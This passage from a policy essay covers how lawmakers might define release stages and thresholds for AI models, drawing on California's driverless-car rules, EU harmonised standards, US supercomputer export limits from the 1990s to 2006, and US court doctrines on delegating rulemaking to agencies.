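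The numbering also makes the levels look like steps that a company must take in order. A company can build a Level 4 car without first building Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, concentrated on Level 4. The DMV avoided this mistake by basing its stages on who is in the car and on evidence from earlier testing. Legislators could make the same mistake with Irene Solaiman's gradient of AI access, which gives a regulator no way to judge whether a particular model is ready to move from one level to the next.

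### Which edition counts

A regulation can make an outside document binding by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) gives several examples. Rules made under the Americans with Disabilities Act require websites to follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, though the Act itself does not mention any web standard. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, adopts an international standard.

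Under the regulations on incorporation by reference, US federal agencies normally have to adopt a particular edition of a standard, and later revisions become binding only if the agency adopts them too. This lets the public read and comment on the text that will bind them. It also prevents a private association from changing the law by revising its own document, which would raise constitutional questions about giving legislative power to a private body. However, a rule can go on requiring an edition that the experts have already replaced.

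California has cited J3016 both as a fixed edition and with future revisions included. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, from an earlier version of the rules, used the September 2016 edition. The California Code of Regulations later cited the April 2021 edition "as may be revised", and the Legislature used the same words in SB 500, a 2021 bill to amend the Vehicle Code. The DMV's 2026 definitions cite the April 2021 edition without those words, but the DMV kept them in a clause requiring companies to certify that cars for driverless testing are Level 4 or 5.

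The difference could decide who needs a permit. If a new SAE edition moved a highway driving system from Level 3 to Level 2, the manufacturer would still need a permit under the DMV's definitions but might not under SB 500. A court would probably follow the statute, since a regulation can't override it, but it would first have to decide whether the legislature could let SAE change the scope of a California law.

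A fixed edition can also protect a rule from political change. The DMV requires companies to send it the crash reports they file under a June 2025 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. If the agency withdraws the order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

Fixed editions would be less practical for AI, because a test of hacking ability may stop distinguishing between models within months, while a definition of driving levels can last for years. An agency that adopted such a test would need a quick procedure for replacing it.

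### How a European standard becomes almost binding

The EU gives standards more legal force than California gives J3016. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or medical devices. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee it. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in the details. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

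A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, and a company may prove compliance in some other way, but few are likely to do so because it means more work and more legal risk.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC gave the job to their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

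The work was difficult partly because JTC 21 couldn't simply copy existing international standards. ISO's existing standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, deals mainly with how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have long written standards for electrical safety, but they have much less experience of deciding when a hiring program is fair enough.

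The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other help were available, or on the later dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

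Fixed dates are the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, slow work on the standards could have delayed the law, and some of the companies that supply experts to the committee would have gained from the delay. This is a problem even if nobody slowed the work on purpose. The AI Act already lets the Commission write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity if the standards bodies fail. The Commission does not appear to have done so for these requirements.

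The JTC 21 standards requested in 2023 are for high-risk systems. No harmonised standard appears to cover general-purpose models yet, so their providers rely mainly on the Code of Practice. Even once finished, the JTC 21 standards would give the Commission no test for when a frontier model can move from selected partners to the public, or from a hosted service to downloadable weights.

### What happens without a test

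The AI Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content give an idea of how a legal duty works without a technical standard. Providers must mark such content in a way that is robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Nemecek and colleagues object that there is no standard for how much editing a watermark, a hidden signal in the content, must survive. They see nothing wrong with leaving the number out of the statute, since legislatures often do so, but somebody has to supply it eventually.

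One test covered four watermarking systems from Google and Meta, with five outputs from each. For text and audio, detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 original outputs but in only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as rewording a passage or altering the playback speed. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and in 19 of 20 altered versions. The samples are very small, but they show how differently systems can perform when every provider may call its own watermark robust.

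A release law that required "adequate" safeguards before public access would have the same gap until somebody published a test. Nemecek and colleagues write that "a rule cannot reference a benchmark that does not exist", and they want experts to consolidate the available tests before regulators set thresholds. This order is right for a watermark, where a delay does limited harm, but if a model might help someone attack a power grid, a regulator may have to act on expert judgement while the test is still being developed.

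### Expertise and who brings it

The main argument for standards bodies is that they bring together people who build and test the technology, whom a legislature or a small agency would struggle to hire. They also work across borders. Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt each new European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones, so a company doesn't have to design its product differently for each country. This would be especially useful for downloadable models, which people can copy to any country within minutes.

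But the committee, JTC 21, doesn't pay most of its experts, and writing a standard can take years of meetings. Large companies can afford to send staff, while charities and universities often can't. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the committee's members in January 2025 and found that about 55% of the 143 came from companies or consultancies. Working for the industry doesn't make an expert's technical advice wrong, but an expert's employer matters more when the committee decides how much risk other people should bear.

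California's experience with safety cases suggests how a regulator can use industry's knowledge without accepting its limits. Companies objected that the DMV was demanding more than a safety case as defined in UL 4600, an existing safety standard for autonomous products. Covington reports that the DMV rejected the objection. The DMV could not have done so if the legislature had tied it to the UL 4600 definition.

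The DMV was also faster than JTC 21. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that it opened the proposed rules to comment in April 2025 and published revised versions in December and January. It adopted them almost exactly a year after first opening them to comment. But the DMV had an easier task, because it was revising a working system for one kind of product, while JTC 21 had to write standards for many kinds of AI from a new law. Agency rules are also open to legal challenge. The California Teamsters, a union, have promised to sue, and Covington adds that some of the design requirements may conflict with federal authority over vehicles.

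### Safety institutes while the standards are late

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want government AI safety institutes to lead in developing documented test methods and risk thresholds for downloadable models until formal standards exist. They would prefer global standards, such as ISO certification, but consider that route too slow for the most advanced AI.

Özcan and colleagues are concerned that developers now make different release decisions about models with the same level of ability. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, and kept the weights private. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated version of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks don't measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about, so the comparison doesn't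 prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it does show that nobody had applied a common test.

Their proposal adds steps between a hosted service and free downloads. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model is above the safety threshold but still valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as medical databases give vetted scientists access to patient data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that never gives them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

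These intermediate steps would be useful in a law, but any vetted researcher could leak the weights, so a regulator should treat even a small release as hard to reverse.

Özcan and colleagues also want specialists in biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure to help set the thresholds. They compare reports on AI and biological weapons by the US National Academies of Sciences and RAND, a research organisation. Both found that current systems could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. The Academies had looked mainly at specialised design tools and RAND at general language models. Competent groups can therefore give a legislature different advice if they study different systems. The institutes could work with intelligence agencies to judge risks that depend on secret information, and publish guidance that leaves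 out the sensitive details.

The institutes may not be able to take on this responsibility. Özcan and colleagues note that the institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on frontier models and Singapore's more on particular applications. They were already unsure about the American one, which has since stopped publishing its research. Much of the work would fall to Britain's AISI, which has no authority over releases in the United States or the EU.

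AISI would not need that authority if other governments adopted its tests. A regulator could specify a dated version of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, and set both the number of tokens a model may use and the success rate that triggers extra safeguards. A body answerable to the country's own voters would then decide what counts as too dangerous, even though AISI wrote the test.

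## US export limits on computers from the 1990s to 2006

A regulator that writes a number into a rule about fast-changing technology has to keep revising the number. The United States has long experience of this with export controls, the kind of law the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. From the early 1990s, companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, and in 2006 Bush replaced the measure of speed it relied on. From late 1997, a statute required the president to report to Congress and wait before changing one part of the rule, but he could still change another part immediately.

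### A speed limit with four tiers

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), explains that a computer with a higher rating has more raw speed in principle but won't necessarily perform better on a particular task. MTOPS measures how many operations a machine could do in a second, whereas training compute measures the total number of operations used to train a model.

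From January 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

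A Chinese university could therefore buy a 5,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, while a Chinese weapons laboratory could not. The rule only worked if the seller knew who would use the computer. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers and installed them where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). In 2000 the Clinton administration dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers. An AI developer can watch how customers use a model it hosts, but if it sends them the weights, it has the same difficulty as a computer seller in knowing who will use them.

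### Seven increases

The table shows the licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. The first two figures date from before the tiers existed.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | 1.4 |
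| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 2.2 |

At first the limit affected only a few supercomputers, which ran at speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Officials expected an eight-chip computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. In 2002 they set it at 190,000 because a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would run at about that speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 limit.

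The market determined the limit. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), Defense Department officials acknowledged that the limit of 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) reflected what companies were selling and what the government thought it could control, not what the machines could do for a foreign military. The limit was already well above 10,000 MTOPS when a 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with that effective performance or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

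### The waiting period

Congress intervened after reports that Moscow and Beijing had got around the controls. Clinton had twice threatened a veto, but he signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 on 18 November 1997 (Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997)). The act left the licence limit in place and added a lower threshold, the notification level, at 2,000 MTOPS. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the procedure:

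1. A company that wanted to sell a computer above the notification level to a tier 3 country had to tell the Commerce Department.
2. Commerce had 24 hours to inform the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the government's arms control agency.
3. If any of these bodies objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a licence.
4. If none of them objected, the sale could go ahead.

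The new duty applied to computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (Commerce rule, Federal Register, 1998). The procedure allowed the sale by default if officials missed the deadline, as Michelle De Mooy's proposal for AI reviews would. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned that the procedure could cause "a bureaucratic logjam". But William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, had testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week (Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*).

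The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, every potential military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US national security. A House bill, *HR 3680*, proposed cutting the wait to 30 days, and in October 2000 Congress shortened it to 60. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the original period as 120 days, but it is 180 in both the bill and GAO's account.

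The licence limit had no such waiting period. On 30 August 2000, Clinton announced that he was raising both thresholds to 28,000 MTOPS. He declared the new licence limit effective immediately, and Commerce added it to its regulations on 13 October. The notification level stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until 26 February 2001. In the meantime, a company selling a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank no longer automatically needed a licence, but it still had to give notice and wait ten days for objections.

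Because of the six-month wait, the notification level was usually out of date. The 12,500 level took effect on 14 August 2000, and Clinton announced its replacement 16 days later. The wait gave Congress time to react, but Congress could block an increase only by passing another law. In the EU, by contrast, either Parliament or the Council can stop a change to the AI Act's compute threshold. The American waiting period slowed the increases but doesn't seem to have prevented any.

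### Reports that did not answer the questions

The reporting duty was meant to make presidents explain their decisions, but GAO repeatedly found that they had not. The August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 military applications, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Defense officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review. The administration also told Congress that most of the affected countries were unlikely to make good military use of such machines. It based this claim on the same study, which had stated that there was not enough information to judge.

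The justification for the 190,000 limit was weaker still. The administration told Congress that 32-chip Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Senior Commerce officials said they did not have the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. There was also little trade to protect, since in 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them.

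The 1996 increase, which predated the statute, had similar problems. GAO found that it relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that these computers could no longer be controlled. GAO also told Congress in 1998 that US manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. So the reporting duty did not noticeably improve the reasoning, but it gave auditors a standard to check that reasoning against.

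In 2006 the Defense Department argued that nobody could list every military use of these computers, because there were too many and computing changed too fast. This is plausible, but GAO pointed out that officials had never asked Congress to change the requirement. Congress had required an assessment that the agencies said they could not make, and had set no penalty for omitting it. A law on AI thresholds could require something more modest, such as the results of a fixed set of tests, and block any threshold increase until an independent auditor confirms that the report includes them.

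### Many small computers

GAO's more basic objection to the controls in 2000 was that a buyer could link ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster that worked on one problem. By 1999 clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. MTOPS also did not measure how quickly a chip could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was outdated.

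Commerce later cited this GAO conclusion to defend the increase to 190,000. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run than a finished machine, so the higher limit still gave foreign militaries something they had struggled to build. Other departments were divided too. The State Department thought fast computers were beyond effective control, while a Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the best stand-alone systems.

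Both sides had a point, because most calculations can be split into parts that many computers work on at once, but a few can't, and for those a stand-alone machine remained valuable. A single speed limit could not separate the two kinds of work. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS also met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. GAO thought this showed how much militarily useful computing power the new limit would allow to be exported, while the State Department thought the controls had been protecting little, since most military work would run on computers that anyone could buy.

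Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness when a developer builds on a model that was below the threshold. This is one of the gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos found.

### A new measure in 2006

Government and industry experts agreed by 2000 that MTOPS needed replacing, but the government kept using it for more than five years. Commerce blamed the 1997 statute, which named MTOPS. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but kept them because the statute required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. The statute's most lasting effect may have been to keep MTOPS in use when hardly anyone still defended it.

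In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts how many high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can do per second at its peak, with extra weight for vector machines, which are built to perform the same calculation on many numbers at once. In February 2006 Bush adopted the measure with a limit for tier 3 of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a unit based on a trillion operations per second. Congress does not seem to have amended the statute's references to MTOPS first, so those references were probably less of an obstacle than Commerce had claimed.

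The change of units made it hard to see how far the limit had risen. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO examined 29 computers that had needed licences since the 2002 increase and found that 28 would not have needed one under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that many of these machines were becoming obsolete, but a computer that is obsolete for the US military may still be useful to another country's weapons programme. GAO also could not determine why the agencies had set the new limit at 0.75, because they had not documented their reasoning. A regulator that changes how it measures AI models could publish a similar comparison, listing the models that would no longer be covered.

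### Limits that adjust themselves

GAO's 2000 report described several ideas for limits that would keep up with technology without a presidential decision. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratory, the Commerce Secretary would check every six months which American chips had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one chip's speed. If the multiple were eight, a 4,000-MTOPS chip would give a limit of 32,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100-MTOPS chip would raise it to 48,800. Another idea was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to join the Top500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful computers. Hooker's proposal to cover a fixed percentile of AI models works much the same way.

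A government official told GAO that an index based on sales was flawed because it had nothing to do with national security. The same objection applies to a ranking such as the Top500. The Top500 also relies on information reported by manufacturers and users, so these private parties could have influenced who needed a licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a self-adjusting limit for AI. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not restrict open models, whose weights are published, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model. The release of a better open model could therefore exempt more closed models without a new rule. The Trump administration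 announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, shortly before most of it was due to apply, so the self-adjusting limit was never tested.

The exemption made sense for export control, since withholding a model from a rival achieves little if the rival can download an equally good one. It would be a poor rule for staged release, because if one developer published the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, every closed model with the same ability would become exempt.

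### Why the limit only went up

The United States restricted computer exports to keep a military advantage. The restrictions lost much of their purpose once other countries could get similar machines elsewhere, which is a reason to raise a limit as hardware becomes common. This reasoning applies less well to AI models, because a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do harm when other companies offer similar ones.

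A 7,000-MTOPS computer could do roughly as many calculations per second in 2004 as in 1996, setting aside flaws in the measure. But the same training compute produces more capable models as methods improve, so an AI threshold may need to fall, which the computer limit never did.

The waiting period in the 1997 act applied to any new notification level, including a lower one. This hardly mattered for computers, because presidents only wanted to raise the level. If Congress copied the clause for AI, a regulator that found a dangerous ability in smaller models would have to wait 60 days before the law covered them. The wait should therefore apply only to increases.

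## Statute against delegated rulemaking

When the United States limited computer exports, a statute helped to keep an outdated measure in use, while presidents could raise the licence limit overnight without a good justification. A law on staged release would involve the same trade-off, because a threshold may go out of date if only the legislature can change it but is easy to weaken if a single official can.

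### What each instrument offers

A statute has more democratic authority than an agency's rule because elected representatives vote on it. It also gives companies firm notice, since a developer can read the threshold before paying for a training run and knows that it won't change until the legislature votes again. A statute is also harder to overturn. A company can challenge an agency's definition in court by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step, but the Institute for Law and AI points out that some of the legal challenges that work against a regulation are not available against a statute. A new president also can't revoke a statute the way Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office.

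Agencies can revise their rules more easily than legislatures can revise statutes. A bill can fail in committee or in either chamber, or a governor can veto it, so legislatures produce fewer and less detailed rules than agencies do. Agencies can also hire specialists, while legislators have to deal with every subject. But an agency has this expertise only if the legislature pays for it. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to a draft of their report, several from respondents who doubted that California's government knew enough about AI to regulate it.

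Legislatures sometimes keep statutes current, as California has by amending its data breach law several times to cover new threats. Fixed thresholds also work well when what they measure changes slowly. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and a bank of that size will probably matter as much to the economy next year as it does now. A fixed threshold for training compute is less suitable, because a training run of 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model next year than it does today.

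The Institute for Law and AI describes a middle course, in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency adds a detailed one that it can update. Biden's order had this structure. For staged release, a statute might cover any model that could substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and list the stages those models must go through. The agency would then decide which tests show that a model can give such help, and what score is too high.

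Under this division, legislators can debate which harms matter without knowing how a particular hacking test works, and the agency can replace the test without reopening that debate. But developers can't apply the broad definition with any confidence until the agency issues its rules.

A statute can also contain a definition that updates itself. For example, it could cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and lift the extra duties once regulators understand them. US chemicals law works roughly like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. Under a similar rule for AI, a model well ahead of all others would start with government testers, while a model much like last year's could go straight to the public. But somebody would have to decide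 when two models are alike, which is much harder than comparing two chemical formulas. The approach also assumes that familiar models are safe enough, but a regulator may understand a model well and know that it is dangerous.

### Principles first, specific rules later

Whoever writes the requirements must also choose how specific to make them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances. Policymakers can also choose a level of detail between the two, and can vary it by requirement.

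For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles. Regulators and independent assessors would closely oversee how developers apply them, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

They base this on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, developers' incentives differ from the public interest, developers can cope with uncertainty, regulators lack expertise and information, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

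An obvious objection to a vague principle is that it leaves the decision to the developer. If a statute requires only that a model be safe before public release, the developer will be the first to decide whether it is. Schuett and colleagues insist on close oversight because they assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. California's SB 53 has the flexibility they propose without the strong oversight, since it lets developers write their own thresholds and legislators removed the independent audits.

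A principle is much less risky if a public body applies it before release, as California's DMV does with the "unreasonable risk" standard for driverless cars. This also fits the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's work than at prescribing it.

Some of the assumptions have weakened since 2024. Repeatable tests of hacking ability now exist, including AISI's simulated network attack, so a specific rule for cyber capability is more practical. It is also less clear that developers can cope with uncertainty, since Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration for a codified process after the June 2026 suspension. A sensible version of the proposal would therefore introduce specific rules for one danger at a time, starting with those that have the best tests.

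The main recommendations by Schuett and colleagues don't include a date for moving from principles to rules. A developer that benefits from a vague standard has an incentive to say that the science isn't ready for rules. A statute could set a deadline by which the agency must either adopt a test for each danger or explain publicly why it cannot.

### Loper Bright and unclear statutes

US courts limit how much rulemaking power a legislature can give an agency and how the agency can use it. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), judges must now use their independent judgement.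 They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Congress authorized the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the department would be less likely to win today, because the statute did not expressly let it define the term.

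Suppose Congress required testing before the "wide release" of a frontier model, and an agency decided that wide release began at 1,000 users. A developer with 5,000 vetted customers could ask a judge to decide what "wide release" means, and the judge would decide how much weight to give the agency's experience with AI.

Congress can avoid this with a few words. The Supreme Court recognised that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, "fill up the details" of a scheme, or regulate within a flexible limit such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of its examples requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the [Nuclear Regulatory] Commission shall promulgate". A release law could refer to "public release, as defined by regulations which the Under Secretary shall issue". Judges would still check that the agency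 had stayed within its powers and reasoned properly, but they would not choose the definition themselves.

The agency's power must also be wide enough to deal with future technology. A federal agency that could change only the number in a compute threshold, like the state agency under SB 1047, could do little if developers found a way to build dangerous models with much less training compute. Safer wording would let the agency change "the measures, tests and values" that determine which models are covered and when they may advance to the next stage.

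When a law is unclear, judges give more weight to an agency's reading of it if the agency adopted that reading when the law was new and has kept it ever since. An agency that revises its position every year as AI models improve would lose that advantage, so it particularly needs an express power to revise.

Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play a leading role in deciding what rules constrain AI. The Institute for Law and AI thinks she probably overstated the effect, since Congress can still delegate clearly. But delegating clearly is hard, because legislators can't always predict which word a new technology will make ambiguous. The ruling concerns federal agencies under a federal statute, so it does not determine how New York's courts would treat rules from the state's new AI office.

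### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon emissions from power plants. Deciding which AI models may reach the public could easily qualify as a major question, because the models are worth billions of dollars and other businesses depend on them.

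The Institute for Law and AI gives a hypothetical example of how delegated rulemaking could go wrong. Congress creates a licensing scheme for frontier models and tells the Bureau of Industry and Security to set and update the technical conditions for coverage. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might rule that a general power to set technical conditions did not clearly include the power to license a whole new part of the industry.

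The major questions doctrine also matters when a president uses an old statute for a new purpose. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers act did not let the president impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs.

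But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on the doctrine, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The three Democratic appointees reached the same result from the statute's text alone. The case therefore leaves some doubt about how far the doctrine extends, but it is a warning to any government that wants to base release stages on a statute that doesn't mention them. It does not settle whether export-control law allowed the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, since that involved a power under a different statute.

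The safest wording states the agency's power and its effect explicitly. Congress could write that the agency "may prohibit the public release of a covered model, or of its weights, until the model meets the conditions in the agency's regulations", and that those conditions may include tests of capability. An agency would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if it relied on a general duty to protect critical infrastructure, or treated a power to collect reports as a power to block releases.

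### Delegation to agencies and private verifiers

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can't simply hand it over. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) that this test is fairly easy to pass if Congress makes clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power.

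The case concerned a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for services in poor and rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge every quarter, and for early 2022 it was 25.2% of the relevant revenue. Congress set no maximum rate and said only that the money must be "sufficient" for the programme. The challengers argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax.

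The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because collecting twice as much as the programme needs would be excessive. Congress had also said who should benefit and what kinds of service they should get.

Two parts of the Court's reasoning are useful for AI. The Court did not require a number in the statute, and pointed out that a limit of $5 trillion would supply one without being a real constraint. A statute that let an agency choose any compute threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 operations would have the same defect. The Court also accepted that Congress could describe the services as an "evolving level", because the FCC still had to meet fixed criteria as technology changed. An agency could likewise revise its release tests repeatedly, as long as their purpose stayed the same.

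A clause requiring release conditions "sufficient to prevent catastrophic risk, and no stricter than necessary" would probably survive a nondelegation challenge if the statute also defined that risk. A clause that let a Secretary halt any AI model, without a purpose or criterion, would be much weaker. It would resemble a 1930s statute that let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products but gave no criteria for when he should. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, one of only two times it has used the nondelegation doctrine against a delegation to the government.

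Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* notes that how much discretion Congress may give an agency still depends on the scope of the agency's power. An agency that controls the release of every frontier model would need more guidance than one that defines a minor technical term. The nondelegation doctrine could also become stricter. Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent in the FCC case, argued in an earlier case that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only the details to agencies. On that view, Congress might have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

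*Notice & Comment*, an administrative law blog, suggests that the Court kept the lenient test because it had already dealt with excessive delegation by ending *Chevron* deference and adopting the major questions doctrine. If so, legislators should worry less about giving an agency too much power than about failing to state that power clearly.

The Court also considered the role of private bodies, which matters for licensed verifiers. A private company calculates the figures from which the FCC sets its charge. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it accepted a scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court likened the FCC's arrangement to the 1940 scheme, because the FCC could revise the company's figures and anyone affected could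 ask the FCC to review the company's decisions afresh.

An independent verification organization could therefore test a model and recommend whether it should advance, with the agency making the final decision. A statute that made the verifier's certificate binding, with no appeal to the agency, would be far more vulnerable, especially if the verifier had financial ties to a rival developer. The agency can keep control without acting on every recommendation. The FCC has 14 days to change the published charge before it counts as approved, and the Court did not object to that arrangement. A release law could use the same kind of deadline.

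These cases pull in different directions, since *Loper Bright* rewards broad, express powers while the other two doctrines make very broad powers risky. A legislature can satisfy all of them by being generous about methods and strict about purpose:

- The agency may define covered models and release stages by regulation, and may replace a measure as well as a number.
- It may forbid a covered model from entering a stage until the model passes the agency's tests.
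- The statute names the harms to prevent and says how much risk is acceptable.
- Verifiers and standards bodies give advice, and the agency decides.

### How long a change takes

A federal agency that wants to change a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final version. The rule takes effect 30 to 60 days later. The Institute for Law and AI estimates that the process up to the final version takes several months to several years. If the rule is economically important, a review by the White House's regulatory office typically adds several months.

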